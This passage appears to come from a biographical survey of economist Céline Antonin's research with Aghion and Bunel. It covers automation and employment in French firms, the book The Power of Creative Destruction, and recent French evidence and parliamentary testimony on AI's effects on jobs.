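Other research on France strengthens the objection. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters increased employment, but their competitors shrank, and the overall effect on industry employment was negative.

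Aghion and colleagues found the opposite at industry level for equipment in general. Industries invested more when their foreign suppliers improved, and a 10% increase in equipment raised an industry's total employment by 9.3%, including the effect of firms opening and closing. Among firms that existed throughout, employment rose by about 5.5% to 5.9%.

The industry result answers the objection within France, but its size is puzzling. If firms take customers from one another, the effect on an industry should be smaller than the effect on a single firm, but here it is two and a half times as large. Aghion and colleagues call the two estimates statistically indistinguishable, but the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 1.2% to 6.1% and 5.9% to 12.7%, barely overlap. New firms entering growing industries may explain part of the difference. The evidence that automation raises industry employment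 is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it does so.

The authors attribute the positive effect to foreign trade. If the second shelving firm is in Italy, French employment rises by 20 and Italy loses the 40 jobs. To test this explanation, they divided industries by how much of French consumption came from imports. Between 1996 and 2017, a 10% increase in equipment was associated with a 4.0% increase in employment in industries with strong import competition and a 1.7% increase in the others. Among individual firms, the response was similar in both groups. This fits the explanation, since a firm can take customers from French rivals in any industry, but an industry as a whole can take them from foreign firms only if it competes with imports.

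The trade test is weaker than the rest of the study because it is a simple comparison that does not use the supplier shocks. It shows a definite effect in the group with the 4.0% estimate. The effect in the other group is uncertain, since the 95% range around the 1.7% estimate runs from about −0.9% to 4.3% and so includes both zero and 4.0%.

Prices provide a second check. In the authors' model, σ equals one plus the ratio of the rise in sales to the fall in price. They used a 9.34% rise in sales and a 1.78% fall in prices, which gives 6.25. The sales figure seems to be a slip, since it matches their estimate for employment, and elsewhere they use 7.95% for sales in the same calculation, which would make σ about 5.5. Both values are plausible for buyers choosing between French and foreign versions of a product, where earlier studies put σ at about 4 to 7.5. Between industries, σ is closer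 to 1, so buyers switching from furniture to clothing, for example, could not have produced such a large rise in sales.

Aghion and colleagues concluded that a country that taxes robots or other machinery may lose jobs to countries that don't. They favoured training workers whom machines might displace, such as older people in routine jobs, but did not test any training programme. They also acknowledged that their results do not show the effect on total employment across all countries. Any part of the French gain that came at other countries' expense would shrink if every country invested at the same rate.

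### Why studies of automation disagree

The companion paper, *The Local Labor Market Effects of Modern Manufacturing Capital* (2023), examines local labour markets, as the 2019 robot study did. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found that employment and wages both rose in areas that invested more in equipment, including automation technology. Their data, which they deposited with the American Economic Association, cover French commuting zones from 2003 to 2016.

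Local wages could rise while wages inside firms stayed flat because one firm rarely hires enough people to change the going wage in its area, but many firms investing at once can. The local paper relies on the timing of investments and uses nothing like the supplier shocks, so an area that was about to prosper for other reasons might also have invested more. It also leaves out any jobs that competitors lost elsewhere in France.

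*The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*, a 2022 survey of the field by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, contrasts two views. In the first, firms that automate cut jobs. The people who lose them push down wages, and cheaper labour may then lead other employers to hire. In the second, automation makes a firm more competitive, so it gains customers and hires, while its rivals may lose jobs. Another version of the survey, *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Automation on Employment*, calls the effect on jobs in the automating firm direct and the effect elsewhere indirect. The two views predict opposite signs for each effect.

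This explains why studies of firms and of areas can disagree even when both are right. A study of firms measures the direct effect, and can overstate it if the comparison firms are losing customers to the ones that automated. A study of an area measures the direct effect plus any indirect effect within that area. Most of the firm-level studies that Aghion and colleagues cite found that employment rose after automation, but a few, including one on the Netherlands, found that it fell. Results for industries and areas are more mixed.

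The results also depend on which machines are studied. Robots are a small and unusual part of industrial equipment, and about half of French robot imports go to the car industry. Firms often install robots to do work that a person was doing, whereas much other equipment improves on existing machines and increases output without displacing anyone. Robots can therefore reduce employment even if equipment as a whole increases it. In the 2023 study, however, employment also rose at firms after they imported robots, as it did at the adopters that Acemoglu and colleagues studied. The studies disagree most clearly about the effects outside the adopting firms.

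Aghion and colleagues suggested that trade could reconcile some of the results. American manufacturers sell mostly at home, so a firm that automates takes customers from other American firms, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in the United States. European firms face more foreign competition, and a study of European countries by David Klenert and colleagues found a positive relationship between robots and employment. But trade can't fully explain the difference, because France is also an open economy, and both the trio's 2019 estimates and those of Acemoglu and colleagues for French industries were negative.

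Mark Curtis and colleagues studied an American tax break that let firms deduct the cost of new equipment sooner, and their findings support the result for equipment in general. Aghion and colleagues report that plants that benefited bought more equipment and employed more people, including production workers, but did not raise wages. This closely matches the French results, even though the cost of investing changed because of a law rather than foreign suppliers.

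### Chinese scientists and the China Initiative

In 2023 Antonin and Aghion also published a working paper, *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?*, with Luc Paluskiewicz, David Strömberg and others. The US Department of Justice began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Some cases were against academics accused of hiding links with China, and working with Chinese colleagues became riskier and more difficult for American scientists. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

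The paper uses publication records to follow researchers in China who had worked with Americans before the policy began. After it began, the average quality of both their publications and their co-authors fell. The effect was stronger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. This suggests that Chinese scientists could not quickly replace what the collaborations had contributed.

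The policy's effect is hard to isolate because of its timing. The United States was also tightening visa rules and fighting a trade war with China, and the pandemic cut off most travel between the two countries little more than a year after the initiative began. Scientists with American partners would have felt these changes more than their colleagues. The results cover only the Chinese side, so they don't measure how much American research lost.

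## The Power of Creative Destruction and public statements on AI

In October 2020, while the factory studies were still in progress, the Paris publisher Odile Jacob published a book for general readers by Aghion, Antonin and Bunel. Harvard University Press published Jodie Cohen-Tanugi's English translation, *The Power of Creative Destruction*, in 2021. The book uses Schumpeterian growth theory to explain subjects as different as the industrial revolution, inequality and climate policy. The three make its arguments jointly, and neither the publisher nor the reviewers credit any chapter to one of them.

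### Keeping innovation open to newcomers

The book starts from the central contradiction of Schumpeterian theory, that the profits which reward innovators also help them block newcomers. Schumpeter predicted that large monopolies would crowd out entrepreneurs and eventually end capitalism (Gordon, 2022, *How to Boost the Payoff from Innovation*). Aghion, Antonin and Bunel are more hopeful because they think the state can keep markets open. They want it to combine patents with strict competition policy, and to support people who lose their jobs.

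In one of their examples, fossil fuel companies lobby against newer forms of energy. The authors would tax carbon, subsidise renewable energy, and give displaced workers unemployment benefits and training. They would also change merger control. Regulators have tended to focus on market shares, but the authors would ask whether a merger makes it harder for small firms to enter and innovate.

*The Power of Creative Destruction* expects the most innovation at a moderate level of competition, so it does not recommend as much competition as possible. A firm with the best technology in its industry will innovate to stay ahead of a new rival, but a firm that is far behind may give up. Where competition is already fierce, further entry can also remove the profits that would reward research.

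### Technological revolutions and jobs

People have long feared that machines would end their work. In the early nineteenth century the Luddites smashed textile machinery in England, and in 1930 John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment". Aghion and colleagues point out in their survey of automation that neither steam power nor electricity caused the mass unemployment some people expected. Their explanation, which they were testing in French factories, is that firms with better machines sell more and therefore hire.

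Odile Jacob's description of the book generalizes this claim, saying that technological revolutions and automation create more jobs than they destroy. The group's own evidence in 2020 was more mixed, since the factory study found job gains but the 2019 study of robots found losses. There have been only a few technological revolutions to learn from, and total employment can hold steady while people in a declining trade face years of hardship.

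The gains can also take decades to arrive. Many American factories first used electricity by replacing their steam engine with one large electric motor and changing nothing else. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work. Economists call such adaptations secondary innovations. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel attribute the delay to the time these take and to institutions that are slow to adjust. Workers may therefore lose their jobs well before the new technology creates others.

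Antonin and her co-authors oppose a tax on robots. Aghion gave a lecture on the question, *Should robots be taxed?* (2020), at the Collège de France the day before the book came out. If firms that automate hire more people, a tax on their machines could eliminate the jobs its supporters want to protect. If the January 2020 factory estimate also holds in reverse, a tax that led a firm to use 10% less machinery would reduce its employment by about 3.4%.

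This evidence does not settle one argument for taxing robots. Many countries tax wages more heavily than machines, so a firm may automate a task even when the machine is no better than the worker. A robot tax could correct that imbalance, though a lower tax on wages would do the same without making machines more expensive.

*The Power of Creative Destruction* recommends Denmark's system of "flexicurity" for workers who lose their jobs. Danish employers can dismiss people easily, and the state supports the unemployed while they look for new work. This protects workers' incomes without preserving particular jobs. The book argues that with such policies, creative destruction need not harm people's health or happiness.

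### Reviewers' objections

Aghion and Antonin had disputed the economist Gordon's pessimism about innovation in 2017, but he called their book "pathbreaking". In *Will Capitalism Save the World?*, the economist Dominique Guellec (2023) also found its general principles convincing. His objections were mostly about how governments could apply them.

Guellec accepted that flexicurity helps people who are between jobs, but doubted that it could help places such as northern France or Baltimore, where the loss of whole industries has left lasting unemployment. In *Les affres de la croissance*, his 2021 review for Finances & Développement, the IMF official Andrew Berg also asked whether such policies were enough for the losers. Antonin's later work does not answer these doubts. The 2023 paper on local labour markets found that areas with more investment gained jobs, but did not examine how to attract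 investment to an area that has lost its main employers.

The authors, like Aghion and Antonin in 2017, want governments to tax income from innovation more lightly than income from monopoly or lobbying. Guellec asked how anyone could separate the two for Jeff Bezos, who is both an outstanding innovator and the beneficiary of Amazon's monopoly power. Stricter merger control and limits on lobbying would avoid part of the problem by reducing monopoly profits before they are taxed. But a tax office would still need a way to tell the two kinds of income apart, and the authors have not provided one.

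Guellec also saw a conflict between strong patents and strong competition, since a patent is itself a monopoly. But the authors have evidence that when the European single market increased competition, innovation rose more in countries that already protected patents well. A firm that faces new rivals has more reason to innovate if it can protect the result. This suggests that patents and competition can work together, but it does not settle how broad a patent should be or how long it should last.

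His objection about research subsidies is easier to answer. The authors criticise France's research tax credit for favouring large firms and prefer the British system, whose terms depend on a firm's size. Yet they warn elsewhere that size thresholds discourage firms just below the threshold from innovating. According to Gordon, they also propose basing support on research spending as a share of sales. A subsidy that rose gradually with that share would need no size threshold.

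The book's view of China has held up less well. It argues that innovation depends on trial and error, which dictatorships tolerate badly, and that all major innovations of the twentieth century came from democracies. Guellec replied that China was already innovative on every available measure. Antonin's 2023 paper on the China Initiative gives the book some indirect support, since it found that Chinese scientists' work suffered when American collaborators withdrew, but it did not test the effect of the political system. In 2026 Bunel himself told French deputies that the United States and China dominate the creation of AI models.

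Gordon's main complaint was that three French economists had relied mostly on American evidence. They did not explain why European productivity growth kept slowing between 1995 and 2005, when American growth doubled, and they said little about bank loans, which matter more to European firms. Gordon also cited an estimate by Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li that only 13% of innovation comes from creative destruction. Existing firms account for the rest, 60% by improving their products and 27% by adding new ones. Gordon used the estimate to support the book's attention to established firms, but it also suggests that creative destruction explains a fairly small part of growth.

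### What Antonin has said about AI

Few of Antonin's public statements on AI are hers alone. She and six others wrote a short chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Harayama, Milano et al., 2021). The chapter's abstract describes a digital transformation that affects work, public space and private life and seems irreversible. Nothing identifies her contribution, so the chapter is weak evidence of her personal views. The OECD listed her as a speaker at its 2024 conference on AI and work, but her speaker page has a biography and no title or text of a talk.

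The fullest record of Antonin's public statements on AI comes from a seminar in Paris on 21 May 2024, where she spoke twice. The French Treasury (DG Trésor), a department of the finance ministry, published the official summary, *Intelligence artificielle et emploi* (2024), which paraphrases each speaker in turn.

In her first talk, Antonin said that earlier technological revolutions had automated tasks, whereas AI also automates ideas. On jobs, she repeated the reasoning of the factory studies and added that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. That figure, from research by David Autor and colleagues, shows how much work has changed but not whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

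Antonin thought it was too early to judge AI's effect. She cited a Goldman Sachs analysis in which Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote that a technology raises national productivity only once about half of firms use it. She described ChatGPT as a secondary innovation because it had made generative AI much easier to adopt. There was already evidence of gains in individual workplaces, including a study in which an AI assistant made customer support staff 14% more productive.

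Forecasts for whole economies varied widely. Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Briggs and Kodnani expected 1.5 points. Over ten years, the lower figure would raise productivity by 1% and the higher one by 16%. Antonin also mentioned Anton Korinek's scenario of "explosive growth", in which AI can do every human task. The summary describes this as 300% growth over ten years, but the slides published by DG Trésor give more than 30% a year, and even 30% would compound to nearly 1,300% over ten years. The 300% figure may come from multiplying 30% by ten.

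In her second talk, on policy, Antonin said that research investment in AI was six times higher in the United States than in Europe, and that a government commission had recommended that France triple its own spending. She wanted Europe to catch up in semiconductors and France to have enough computing power of its own, partly to keep sensitive data out of foreign hands. She called for three kinds of training: engineering for people who design AI systems, management training for those who introduce them into firms, and a basic introduction for everyone. As in the book, she wanted competition policy to make sure newcomers could enter the market.

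Other speakers made the strongest claims about jobs. Gilbert Cette said that fears that new technology would cause a net loss of jobs had always proved unfounded. Angelica Salvi Del Pero of the OECD reported that employers had so far seen no net effect on jobs from AI. The summary attributes no forecast of AI's net effect on employment to Antonin and does not mention flexicurity or a robot tax in her talks.

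Antonin seems to have made no comparable statement in 2025 or 2026. Aghion, who co-chaired the government commission, has since written for the business school IESE that he is "cautiously optimistic" about AI's effects on employment, productivity and growth, provided that governments adopt the right policies. Antonin's talks are compatible with that view, but she does not seem to have expressed it herself.

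### French evidence from 2025 and 2026

Aghion and Bunel have continued to study AI in French firms with other economists, including Antonin Bergeaud, whose first name is easily confused with Céline Antonin's surname. The three worked with Paul Delbouve on a July 2025 study of AI adoption.

Bunel described some of this research to a parliamentary committee on 8 April 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (2026), he said firms that adopted AI before 2021 had cut jobs in the occupations the AI targeted and added jobs in others. He attributed the new jobs to higher productivity. These results fit the book's argument, but they concern technology that predates generative AI. Bunel acknowledged that such studies always lag behind the technology, and that the pandemic makes the effect of AI harder to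 isolate.

Bunel also accepted a limit to the argument. One deputy, Olivier Fayssat, predicted that AI would reduce ten notary's clerks to one, since their office would not get ten times as many deeds to process. Bunel replied that manufacturers gain market share by automating, but that firms in purely domestic markets, such as notaries, may not. Many of the office jobs that AI can affect serve local customers, so the factory results, which the authors had explained by foreign trade, are a poor guide to them.

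Demand can still grow at home if AI makes a service cheaper. In *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l’emploi ?*, a review for the French Treasury, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026) cite an OpenAI researcher's estimates of how strongly demand responds to price. Demand for firefighting hardly changes, but a 1% fall in the price of graphic design or software raises demand for it by more than 1%, so cheaper production could preserve or even create jobs in those fields.

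Chopard and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on total employment so far. Of five recent estimates, three show no effect, one for the United Kingdom is negative, and one for Europe ranges from zero to slightly positive. The researchers partly attribute this to slow adoption, since only 18% of French firms used AI in 2025. That is far below the 50% threshold Antonin had cited, so her account of earlier revolutions would predict little effect yet. For the same reason, the lack of an effect today is weak evidence of what will happen when most firms use AI.

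The review also reports that firms that adopt AI create more jobs than they eliminate, possibly at the expense of competitors that don't adopt it. The factory studies had the same problem. Bunel concluded from this that the worst outcome for French employment might come from adopting AI too slowly and losing customers to foreign firms. Chopard and colleagues agree that French firms must invest in AI to stay competitive.

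The clearest warning signs concern young people. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025. A Danish study found no such effect. INSEE's *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) reports that employment in computer services fell in both France and the United States. In France, it fell by 3.0% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, with all the losses among people under 30. Employment in the older groups rose slightly.

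AI may not be the main cause. The French economy was also weakening, and young workers usually suffer first in a downturn because more of them have temporary contracts. Company announcements are not much more reliable. Employers attributed between 4.5% and 6.2% of the layoffs announced in the United States in 2025 to AI, but in one survey 59% of American companies admitted citing AI to explain hiring freezes. Bunel told the deputies that AI can be a good excuse for a firm in difficulty.

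Even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys, the transition could be expensive. Chopard and colleagues cite simulations by Léonard Bocquet in which the slow movement of workers into new jobs reduces the economic benefit of robots in France by 40%. Bunel again recommended the Danish model, and told the deputies that Danish firms had matched American ones in adopting AI while being required to help pay for workers' career changes. He added that people might have to reinvent themselves every ten years, which would require very different training from today's.

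Axelle Arquié, an economist at the French research centre CEPII, was more sceptical at the same hearing. When a factory closes, she said, its workers do not become data scientists, so training alone will not be enough. If AI permanently reduced the number of jobs, governments would need other ways to provide people with an income. Arquié also asked what France could redistribute if the wealth from AI accumulated in the United States and China, so she put public investment in French AI infrastructure ahead of every other policy.
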